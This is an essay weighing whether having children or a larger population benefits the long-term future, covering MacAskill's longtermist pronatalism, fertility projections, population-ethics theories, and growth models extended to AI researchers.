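# Is having children, or a larger population, good for the long-term future?

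## The claim that having children helps the future

Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children, or that society should encourage them to. Its defenders have usually appealed to religion, the nation or the funding of pensions. A newer defence comes from longtermism. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". MacAskill and some other longtermists hold that having children can make that future better, because the children may live good lives and because they contribute to other people's lives. Philosophers, environmentalists and feminists have objected on different grounds.

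The debate relies on two demographic measures. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The replacement rate is the total fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself, about 2.1. The economists Geruso and Spears (2023) explain in *With a Whimper* that it is not exactly 2 because humans naturally have about 105 boys for every 100 girls. So 100 women need about 205 births to have 100 daughters, plus one or two more to make up for children who die young. The replacement rate is higher where many children die.

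### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill begins the case for longtermism in *What We Owe The Future* (2022) with "Future people count. There could be a lot of them." Much later in the book, he begins his argument about having children by claiming that a sufficiently good life is good for the person who has it. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, a critic of the book, locates this point on page 188 and quotes much of the surrounding text in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (2023). The premise covers only children whose lives go well. It fits most easily with the total view (other things equal, an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing), and many philosophers reject it.

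The next premise is that children benefit other people. MacAskill writes on page 187 that children grow up to pay taxes and build infrastructure, and that "they develop and champion new ideas about how to live". Someone who thinks that creating a happy person doesn't benefit that person can still accept this premise, because the people who benefit exist anyway. But the passage lists only benefits, and the argument requires that these outweigh the schooling, care and land that children need and the emissions they cause. They may well do so for a typical child in a working economy, though the list doesn't establish that.

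Then comes technological stagnation, where the argument turns properly longtermist. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, traces the steps across pages 150 to 155 of the book. Each discovery uses up some of the easy ones, so further progress takes more researchers. Researchers come out of the population, and as countries grow richer their people have fewer children. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine that all the world's new technology came from Switzerland alone. Progress would crawl, and with a shrinking population "the entire world will be in the position of Switzerland". (Schliesser's answer is that the world could educate far more of its existing people to Swiss standards, an option he thinks MacAskill passes over.)

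Slow progress matters to a longtermist because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A civilisation that stalls after inventing the means of destroying itself, but before inventing the defences, stays exposed for longer. If, for illustration, the chance of an existential catastrophe were 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a century would be about 90%, and a thousand years about 37%. On this reasoning, people are valuable partly because they shorten the dangerous period by speeding up progress. But the argument concerns billions of people over centuries, and the effect of one couple's child would be too small to measure. It also assumes that research will continue to need human researchers.

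From these premises MacAskill draws a conclusion about climate. In July 2022 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), that the idea that having children is bad because of their carbon footprint "only looks at one side of the ledger". People emit carbon dioxide, but they also innovate, lead happy lives and sometimes change other people's morals for the better. This is a fair objection to anyone who counts only the emissions, but it doesn't show that the benefits are greater, and it doesn't apply to a critic who has considered both and still thinks the emissions outweigh the benefits.

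However, MacAskill opposes governments' "limiting access to contraception or banning abortion" (page 188). Cowen asked him why, if more happy people are a good thing and subsidising births is acceptable, we shouldn't also penalise people for not having children. MacAskill compared having children to giving to charity. He thinks it is good that people donate, but he doesn't think this justifies locking up those who don't.

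He also qualifies the claim on grounds of scale. He told Cowen that a really successful fertility programme might raise world population by 10%, or about a billion people, whereas extinction would mean the loss of "trillions upon trillions of lives". He therefore thinks that how many people should be alive today depends mostly on how their number affects humanity's long-term prospects.

### Three claims that come apart

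People who quote MacAskill, whether they agree with him or not, often fail to distinguish three claims: that having one more child is good, that a larger population now is good, and that a long future with many people is good.

His own numbers show how a person can care enormously about the long-term future and hardly at all about this decade's birth rate. Geruso and Spears describe a diagram on page 15 of the book in which each stick figure stands for ten billion people. If ten billion people were alive on Earth at a time for 500 million years, the diagram would need five million figures, representing 50 quadrillion lives. An extra billion people today would add a tenth of one figure. Counting lives alone, that is worth as much as cutting the probability of extinction by one part in fifty million.

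The claim about one more child is also separate. A couple may have good reason to think their child will live well and help others, but that is not evidence about whether the world would be better with nine billion people than with eight. A larger population now does not guarantee a longer future either, since more people could help deal with a threat but could also create one. Geruso and Spears, who argue for the benefits of a larger population, say they leave aside threats whose likelihood depends on how many people are alive.

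Sustained low fertility connects the claims, since the people in MacAskill's diagram would all need parents. Geruso and Spears calculate what would happen if the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the United States figure for 2020. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and fewer than 30 billion more would follow, leaving three of the diagram's five million stick figures.

### Where fertility stands in late 2026

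World fertility is now about 2.2 children per woman, and experts disagree about whether that is just above or just below replacement. *Global population to peak this century*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, gives a rate of 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) cites estimates of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau.

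The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% in the UN's estimate a decade earlier.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN projects. Even the UN's low-fertility scenario puts the peak later, around the early 2060s (Buchholz, 2026, *Global population growth is slowing*). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that "humanity is likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026 (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20 than 2.1 because child mortality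 is higher in poor countries (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

Population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations already alive haven't had their children yet and their parents are still living. Demographers call this momentum. In Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde puts the delay before population starts to fall at 15 to 30 years.

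The evidence for the earlier date is that recent births keep falling short of projections. Aris reports that in 37 countries with recent data, parents had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found a downward national trend in 219 of them, with none levelling off. In the UN's favour, Geruso and Spears estimate that its 1990 projection for 2025 missed by only 3.6%. But momentum makes population size fairly easy to forecast a few decades out, and the present dispute is about fertility, which is harder to forecast. The shortfall in 37 countries also doesn't establish a shortfall everywhere, and the date will depend heavily on sub-Saharan Africa, the one major region where fertility is still well above two births per woman. It seems safest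 to treat the UN's date as the late end of the plausible range.

### The arithmetic of shrinking

If fertility stays at F, each generation is about F ÷ 2.1 times the size of the one before. At a rate of 1.5 the ratio is about 0.71. After ten generations, roughly three hundred years, the ratio has multiplied itself ten times over:

8 billion × (1.5 ÷ 2.1)¹⁰ ≈ 280 million

The population halves about every two generations. This calculation ignores population momentum and longer lifespans, which delay the decline but don't stop it. The table compares the same calculation, for several fertility rates, with Geruso and Spears's fuller model, which follows the UN projection to 2100 and then assumes that every country's fertility gradually moves to the stated rate.

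| Long-run fertility rate | Each generation relative to the last | 8 billion after ten generations | Year births fall below 10 million (Geruso and Spears) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 1.7 billion | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 0.79 | 760 million | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 280 million | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 30 million | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 5 million | 2270 |

The world had around 140 million births in 2022, and last had as few as ten million a year around 800 BCE. Geruso and Spears admit that ten million is an arbitrary marker.

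All of this depends on fertility staying low. Geruso and Spears looked at completed fertility, the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, among women born since 1950. It has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records and has not climbed back above 2 in any of them. The record is striking, but it spans only about one generation of birth years, while the table covers ten generations.

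A well-known objection is that high-fertility groups would come to predominate. If the Amish, for example, keep having large families while the rest of the population shrinks, eventually most people will be Amish and the population will grow again. This argument works if enough of the children stay in the group. Ignoring converts, a group grows only when its fertility multiplied by the share of children who keep its ways exceeds 2.1. A group averaging six children per woman can lose almost two-thirds of them and still grow, while one averaging 2.5 must keep more than 84%.

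Geruso and Spears reply that both numbers have been changing in ways that weaken the objection. High fertility used to mean six children per woman and now often means 2.5. They followed sixteen groups in India, divided by education, region and religion, and fertility was falling in all of them. Children also leave high-fertility groups, and studies of how far fertility passes from parents to children find a positive but small link. The process is also slow. In a simulation they cite, a consistently high-fertility minority took about seven centuries to make a major difference to world population.

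The reply is a good objection to the view that such groups will prevent the decline. It gives weaker support for predicting extinction, which would require every group, however small, to stay below replacement until no one was left.

### Musk's claim

In July 2022 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that a collapsing birth rate is "the biggest danger civilization faces by far". The article *Peak human* quotes him as predicting that "low birth rates will end civilisation". Whether either statement is right depends on which of three outcomes he means.

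The world's population is likely to decline slowly. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of world fertility staying below replacement out to 2300. The UN projects only a small early decline, of about 1% between the peak and 2100.

Fertility rates alone can't tell us whether a shrinking population would lead to collapse, meaning the breakdown of the specialised economy that keeps modern technology running. That also depends on how few people can sustain such an economy. Geruso and Spears are unsure whether a much smaller population could. A later version of their chapter, *Depopulation and longtermism*, describes the population falling to a few hundred million over a few centuries, and leaves open whether it would then stabilise.

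Extinction through low births alone would take longer still. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) assumes fertility stays at about 1.35 and projects fewer than 10,000 people by the year 3000. Any fertility rate below replacement eventually brings the population to zero if it never changes, so the result mostly reflects the assumption that the rate stays fixed for most of a millennium. Geruso and Spears call it "silly" to extend their own projection of population decline forever.

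They worry that a small population would be easier to wipe out. Suppose an asteroid is coming and deflecting it costs a fixed sum. If average incomes are the same, a 0.1% tax on ten billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on ten million. This is a good reason to care about the size of the population in 2400. But it doesn't support the certainty in Musk's prediction, or show that low birth rates are a greater threat than nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, either of which could kill billions within a few years. A decline lasting three centuries gives ten generations a chance to reverse it, although Geruso and Spears point out that no government has yet found out how.

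## Whether adding happy people makes the world better

Low fertility means that many people who could have lived never will. Population ethics is the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One of its questions is whether the absence of these people makes the world worse even if it affects nobody else. MacAskill thinks it does. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, quotes him as holding that an extra person with a good enough life is "good in and of itself".

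The total view ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, so it implies that adding happy people makes the world better if everyone else's wellbeing stays the same. A life at zero wellbeing is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If N people have an average wellbeing of Q, the sum is N × Q, and doubling N while Q stays the same doubles the sum. A civilisation that lasts twice as long at the same size also contains twice as many lives. This is why MacAskill can write that a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good", provided its people are well off. But if doubling the population halved average wellbeing, the total would not change.

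*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* defines one future as twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is worth the same as a guarantee of the second. MacAskill told Cowen in the Conversations with Tyler interview that he wouldn't give up one galaxy full of bliss for an even chance of 20 billion flourishing galaxies, even though the gamble is about ten billion times better if value grows in proportion to population. He also thought it would be hard to find a plausible theory that justified this intuition.

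### The repugnant conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the best-known objection to the total view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For example, 10 billion people with excellent lives, at a wellbeing of 80 each, have a total wellbeing of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at a wellbeing of 1 each, have a total of 1,000 billion, so on the total view the second world is better. However happy the first population is, a large enough second population will have a higher total. Parfit called this implication the repugnant conclusion.

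Someone who rejects the total view can still be led to the same place. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, set out Parfit's "mere addition" argument, which we can illustrate with numbers:

1. Start with 10 billion people at 80.
2. Add 10 billion more people at 60, at no cost to the first group. The newcomers are glad to be alive and they hurt no one, so this doesn't seem to make the world worse.
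3. Compare the result with a world of 20 billion people who are all at 72. This world has a higher total (1,440 billion against 1,400 billion), a higher average (72 against 70) and no inequality, so it seems better.
4. If the third world is better than the second, and the second is no worse than the first, then the third seems better than the first.

Each round doubles the population and takes a tenth off everyone's wellbeing. After 42 rounds everyone is just below 1.

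Some philosophers accept the conclusion and distrust the revulsion people feel at it. People are bad at grasping very large numbers, and may picture themselves as members of the populations they compare. They may also imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, although by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. These are good reasons to be cautious about the revulsion, though the last applies only to people who have misunderstood the example.

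### Ways out and what they cost

The main alternatives to the total view give these scores:

| View | Value of a population | 10 billion people at 80 | A trillion people at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 800 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Average | Q | 80 | 1 |
| Critical level of 5 | N × (Q − 5) | 750 billion | −4,000 billion |

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has worse problems. If only one person existed, in agony, it implies that creating a million more people in very slightly milder agony would improve the world. It also implies that adding a million miserable people at −50 to the 10 billion people at 80 would be better than adding a billion happy people at 60, because the miserable people would lower the average only to 79.99, while the happy people would lower it to about 78.2. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

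However, the average view may favor more births than it seems to, because it counts the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill think people today are raising that average, because welfare has improved so much in recent centuries. If they are right, a child with an ordinary modern life may raise it too.

On a critical-level view, an extra person improves the world only if their wellbeing is above some threshold. With a threshold of 5, adding a trillion people at 1 makes the world worse by 4 trillion, while adding 10 billion people in torment, at −100, makes it worse by only 1.05 trillion. So this view also implies the sadistic conclusion. In *Population axiology*, Greaves describes a dilemma about where to set the threshold. If it is low, a huge population just above it is still better than a smaller, excellent one, but as it rises, adding people makes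 the world worse in more cases where their lives are worth living.

A more complicated version replaces the threshold with a range, say from 0 to 5, within which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. This avoids both conclusions as stated. But it implies that the trillion people at 1 can't be ranked against the 10 billion at 80, while most of those who find the conclusion repugnant think that outcome is plainly worse than the 10 billion at 80.

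In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) examined why nobody had found an adequate theory. He and others have proved impossibility theorems showing that no theory can satisfy several principles that each seem hard to deny. In one typical set, a theory must avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion, and must rank an equal population above an unequal one of the same size with less total wellbeing. Greaves points out that a theory can avoid the impossibility in every one of these theorems by accepting the repugnant conclusion or a close relative of it. She adds that giving up consequentialism doesn't help, since Arrhenius proved similar results about what people ought to choose.

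*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement in *Utilitas* by 29 researchers, including MacAskill and Greaves. The signatories agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agreed that we shouldn't doubt that ethics makes sense just because many plausible principles imply this conclusion, and that a theory's other properties matter too and may be decisive. They disagreed about the reasons for these claims, did not endorse the total view, and took no position on any population policy.

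One of their arguments is that other views have repugnant implications too. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with an average wellbeing of −10. Adding 10 billion people at 80 raises the average to about −1.8, while adding 100 trillion people at 1 raises it to nearly 1. So even on the view that a population is better when its average wellbeing is higher, adding a huge number of barely worthwhile lives can be better than adding fewer very good ones.

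MacAskill told Cowen that the repugnant conclusion was the "least bad" bullet to bite. But he isn't certain of the total view, and he thinks we should compromise between the theories we find plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 80% confident in the total view and 20% confident in a critical level of 5. Weighting the two scores by confidence gives:

0.8 × N × Q + 0.2 × N × (Q − 5) = N × (Q − 1)

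The compromise is to set the critical level at 1. In the example above, 800 billion people at welfare level 2 would still be better than 10 billion at 80. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, reports that MacAskill adopts a "low but positive critical level" and considers this practically identical to the total view. Plant objects that the book presents its case as uncontroversial when many philosophers still dismiss the total view.

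### Why this doesn't tell anyone to have children

The repugnant conclusion compares two imaginary worlds that nobody today can choose between. In the actual world, the total view requires counting how an extra person affects everyone else. Suppose 8 billion people each have a welfare level of 50, for a total of 400 billion. Adding another billion people at that level would raise the total to 450 billion. But if the larger population lowered everyone's welfare to 44, the total would fall to 396 billion. We can't work out from the total view which of these would happen.

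Even if adding happy people makes the world better, it does not follow that people must have children. In *The No Duty No Good Fallacy*, Chappell compares having a child to donating a kidney. Saving a dialysis patient is good, but nobody is obliged to give up a kidney to do so, and he thinks pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than donating one.

### Making people happy and making happy people

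In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson said he was "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Person-affecting views develop this idea by holding that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. If a couple decide against having a child, there is no child who misses out. Plant, who is sympathetic to these views, argues that MacAskill's premise "future people count" contains an unstated claim that is harder to accept, that hypothetical people count.

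MacAskill borrows an objection to neutrality from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 5, or the same child with a wellbeing of 100. If adding a child makes the world neither better nor worse, then having the child at either level seems exactly as good as having no child. The two outcomes with a child must then be equally good, which is absurd.

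Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that the wellbeing of hypothetical people matters. I don't think this reply works, since the same child is better off in one case than in the other, and a person-affecting view can recognise that. A better reply is that "neither better nor worse" needn't mean "equally good", because the outcomes might be incomparable.

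Most people who sympathise with person-affecting views also accept an asymmetry: it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. MacAskill asks why, if there are reasons against creating miserable people, there wouldn't also be reasons for creating happy ones. He also cites a 2022 psychological study by Caviola and colleagues, which found that people's intuitions are symmetrical. As Hyde points out, a survey can't settle whether those intuitions are correct.

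A more serious problem is that the asymmetry implies an empty world would be better than one where almost everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a rare disease that makes life not worth living. If the good lives count for nothing, they cannot outweigh the few bad ones.

The main objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. A different egg or sperm would have produced a different person, so any large policy soon changes who is born. Suppose a government can conserve a resource or use it up. If it conserves the resource, 10 billion people will live at a welfare level of 80 two centuries from now. If it uses the resource up, 10 billion different people will live at a level of 40. Using it up makes nobody in the second group worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. A strict person-affecting view therefore can't explain why using up the resource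 is worse.

MacAskill concludes that it must be good to add happier people. Hyde objects that improving the future is different from adding people to it, and the objection is a good one here because there will be 10 billion people whether or not we conserve the resource. Greaves describes a theory by Ralf Bader on which outcomes are comparable whenever they contain the same number of people. On that theory, conserving the resource can be better, while adding a billion people is not an improvement. But the theory also has the awful implication that 10 billion people in bliss would be incomparable with 10 billion and one in misery. The non-identity problem is a strong reason to reject the strict view, but a much weaker reason to think that more people are better.

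Longtermists also argue from extinction. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. If he is right, the loss from extinction must include the people who would have lived later. Bramble responds by imagining a distant utopia where humanity has accomplished everything it can, and people unanimously decide not to have children and die content. He finds nothing to regret in this, though trillions of happy people will never exist. He thinks ordinary extinction seems bad, beyond the harm to its victims, because it is sad.

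I doubt the utopian case settles much, since a supporter of the total view will just regret the decision. But it suggests that some of our horror at extinction is about unfinished projects, which is a reason to want successors, though not to want as many as possible.

The philosopher Tina Rulli argues that effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of helping others, need not be pronatalist longtermists. MacAskill's case for a well-populated future assumes that the good in it will outweigh the bad. Rulli replies that his case leaves out moral considerations that most people accept. On her alternative, which she calls a critical benefit theory, we can focus on preventing and relieving serious harm to the generations who will exist, without trying to make those generations larger. Her theory supports much of longtermists' existing work on pandemics and climate change, but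 gives less support to the claim that the absence of future generations would be a loss in itself.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how much is at stake on the total view if humanity could settle other stars. He assumed that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷:

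10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ lives per century

Roughly 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second that space settlement is delayed. If only biological humans count, and each star could support 10 billion of them, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

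On the total view, a billion extra people today would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of a second of earlier settlement, even on the lower estimate. Their wellbeing is therefore almost irrelevant compared with their effect on humanity's chances of survival. If they raised existential risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, the harm would outweigh the benefit of progress coming 10,000 years sooner. Lowering the risk by the same amount would be a far better reason to want them than their own happiness.

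Bostrom's argument changes on a person-affecting view, where extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut short existing people's lives by an average of about 40 years. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty or disease. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, the speed of settlement would matter as well as safety. In either case, the person-affecting view gives no reason to create more people for their own sake.

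### Benatar's asymmetry

Antinatalism is the view that bringing people into existence is generally wrong or bad. Its best-known defender is the philosopher David Benatar, who argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He makes four claims:

- The presence of pain is bad.
- The presence of pleasure is good.
- The absence of pain is good, even if there is nobody to enjoy it.
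- The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody is deprived of it.

According to one argument, a person who exists has both pain and pleasure, but if that person had never existed, the absence of the pain would be good and the absence of the pleasure would not be bad. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. The argument applies however little pain a life contains, so it implies that a blissful life with one pinprick is worse than never existing.

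The best reply is that Benatar judges the absence of pain and the absence of pleasure by different standards. Nobody exists to enjoy the absence of pain, so it can be good only in the sense that the pain would have been bad for the person who would have existed. But in the same sense, the absence of pleasure is bad, because the pleasure would have been good for that person. If an absence can instead be good or bad only for someone who actually exists, neither absence is good or bad.

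Benatar would answer that his asymmetry explains why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. A simpler explanation, from Chappell's kidney comparison, is that creating people is very demanding and refraining usually isn't. In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, Häyry and Sukenick (2024), who are antinatalists themselves, call the asymmetry argument "incomprehensible". They argue instead that parents can give life meaning only by manipulating their children into valuing reproduction.

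### Views that put suffering first

Suffering-focused views give special priority to preventing suffering, but they don't require Benatar's claim that every life is a harm. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Magnus Vinding argues that even if new happy lives are good, they may be unable to outweigh extreme suffering. Simon Knutsson describes a theory by the philosopher Clark Wolf on which we should rank outcomes first by how much misery they contain and consider anything else only to break ties.

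Counting only the reduction of suffering is attractive partly because the total view can rank a world containing torment above an excellent one. Suppose 10 billion people live in torment, each with a welfare of −80, and 2 trillion others each have a welfare of 1. The total is 1,200 billion, more than the 800 billion of our original excellent world. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, argues that views which count only the reduction of suffering avoid it.

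The strongest reply is that Wolf's ranking makes an empty world better than one with billions of wonderful lives and a single life made miserable by a rare disease, and no number of extra wonderful lives could change that. This seems at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

Three of these positions count against a larger future population even if most lives in it are good. Benatar's does so because he considers every life a harm. Wolf's ranking and the strict asymmetry do so if any of the extra people would be miserable, and some almost certainly would be. If one life in a thousand is miserable, doubling a population of 10 billion adds 10 million miserable lives, and on these views the 9.99 billion good ones can't outweigh them.

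On a milder view, where suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, adding the extra people would still be good if the good lives were at 80 and the bad ones at −80. MacAskill accepts some asymmetry of this kind, since he thinks the worst possible world is much more bad than the best is good.

Even a strict suffering-focused view doesn't automatically support fewer births today, because a smaller human population might not reduce total future suffering, which includes the suffering of animals. An essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) calls the overlap between antinatalism and reducing suffering a "suspicious convergence".

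## What more people do for everyone else: ideas, emissions and the effect of AI

On the total view, whether a larger population would be better depends partly on how the extra people affect everyone else. Economists who expect them to do more good than harm usually point to ideas. Dean Spears explained to Oppenheimer (2025), in *Making the Case for People*, that only one person can take a given antibiotic pill, but any number of factories can use its formula. A larger population needs more pills but can use the same formula. If it also discovers more formulas, everyone in it can be better off.

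### Growth in a shrinking world

The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, built this idea into a model where the population declines. Knowledge grows according to this equation:

growth rate of A = α N^λ A^(−β)

- A is the stock of knowledge.
- N is the population. Everyone has some chance of coming up with an idea.
- α is how good people are at finding ideas.
- λ is how much extra people add. If λ = 1, doubling the population doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is lower, people partly duplicate each other's work.
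- β is how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If β = 0, they get no harder.

The population shrinks at a constant rate η. Income per person is A^σ, where σ is how strongly knowledge raises income.

Suppose income per person is growing by 1% a year when the population starts to shrink by 1% a year for good. The total number of years people will live from then on is N ÷ η, or 100 times the starting population. So if λ = 1, all future research will equal what the starting population could do in a century. If ideas get no harder to find, that research will produce as much growth as a century at 1% a year, so income per person will level off at about 2.7 times its starting level.

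If ideas do get harder to find, income levels off sooner:

final income ÷ today's income = (1 + g ÷ γη)^(γ/λ)

Here g is the current growth rate of income, and γ (equal to λσ ÷ β) is the percentage by which long-run income rises when research effort rises by 1%. Jones takes γ to be about 1/3, based on studies of how quickly research has become less productive. With λ = 1, the formula gives (1 + 3)^(1/3), or about 1.6. Allowing for other values of λ, he estimates that final income would be 60–90% above today's.

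A constant population avoids this stagnation. Its income grows more slowly as ideas get harder to find, but never stops growing, and within a century it reaches the level at which the shrinking population's income stops rising. Nobody in either scenario becomes poorer than people are today. A longtermist would worry about the stagnation itself, which MacAskill thinks would leave civilisation exposed to catastrophe for longer.

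### How much difference the numbers make

In *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso argue that a stable population would be better in the long run than one that shrinks generation after generation. Life is much richer, healthier and longer than it was in 1800, and they attribute this to discoveries made since. They told Oppenheimer it was implausible that we would know as much today if the population had stayed at its 1800 level of 1 billion. They are probably right, but history is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because discoveries also caused population growth by keeping children alive.

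*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso, Spears and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a larger population would raise productivity by comparing two futures. In the first, the world follows the UN's projection to 2100, and fertility then settles at 1.66 children per woman. In the second, fertility rises immediately to replacement level in every country now below it, and the world's population levels off at about 13.5 billion. By 2200, the second future has 90% more people than the first. Its productivity is only about 3% higher in 2100 and more than 10% higher in 2200. For several decades it also produces less per person, because children cost money long before they start work.

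In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander argued that other influences on innovation would matter far more than a fall in population. Between 1820 and 1920, when the world had 10–20% of today's population, people invented the railway, the car, the aeroplane and radio. Alexander suggested that science needs about ten times as many researchers each century to keep up its pace. Without them, it might be advancing at 10% of today's speed by 2100 even if the population did not fall, and a 30% smaller population would reduce that to 7%.

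This is a good reply to anyone worried about the year 2100. But going from 10% to 7% still means losing almost a third of the remaining progress, and the loss will grow past 30% if the population keeps halving.

Dave Karpf thinks population decline may well stop. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a critical review of *After the Spike*, he writes that he knows of no economist's hundred-year prediction that has held up, and that low birth rates today don't prevent later generations from choosing larger families. But in a version of Jones's model where people choose how many children to have, a society that tolerates decline for too long can keep shrinking even if it then adopts the best possible policy.

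### Adding AI researchers

All these estimates assume that people do the research. Suppose there are also M AI researchers, whose quality-adjusted number grows at rate m. The following illustration is ours, not Jones's. We replace N in his equation with total research effort, which depends on how people and AI combine.

If AI researchers can do everything human researchers do, total research effort is N + M. As the population shrinks, M becomes nearly all of that effort, so the total grows at about m. Income growth then settles at γm, the rate at which the extra effort just offsets ideas getting harder to find. If γ is about 1/3 and m is 3%, income grows by about 1% a year, no matter how small the population gets.

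If research needs both people and AI, we can write total effort as N^(1−a)M^a, where a, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the work AI does. Effort then grows at am − (1−a)η, so income growth continues only while am exceeds (1−a)η.

| Who does the research | Long-run income growth | With m = 3% and η = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People only | None | 0% |
| People or AI (N + M) | γm | 1% |
| Both needed, a = 0.5 | γ(am − (1−a)η) | 0.33% |
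| Both needed, a = 0.2 | None, since am is less than (1−a)η | 0% |

AI research effort is growing far faster than 3% a year. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) cites an estimate that US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Growth that fast can't last long, but even if a were just 0.1, m would only need to stay above 9% to outweigh a population shrinking by 1% a year.

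The formula for "both needed" favors AI by assuming that enough AI researchers can make up for almost any shortage of people. If every discovery instead took a fixed number of human hours that no AI could replace, the number of people would limit research again, and Jones's original result would still hold.

### Which case the evidence favours

In mathematics, AI can already replace people at proving theorems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines results on 372 open problems that OpenAI published in October 2026. By OpenAI's count, it fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% it supplied a complete proof that a computer can check, and within days it had withdrawn three of the other results or similar ones. Each result took about three hours of computing and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge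 of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The picture is more mixed in AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. On its original plot, this length doubled every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff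 found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published earlier that month, examined how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

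N + M better describes research whose results a computer can check. People are still needed to choose questions and judge answers, so N^(1−a)M^a fits that work better, with the exponent a rising quickly. In either case, a population decline of 1% a year seems unlikely to determine how fast knowledge grows.

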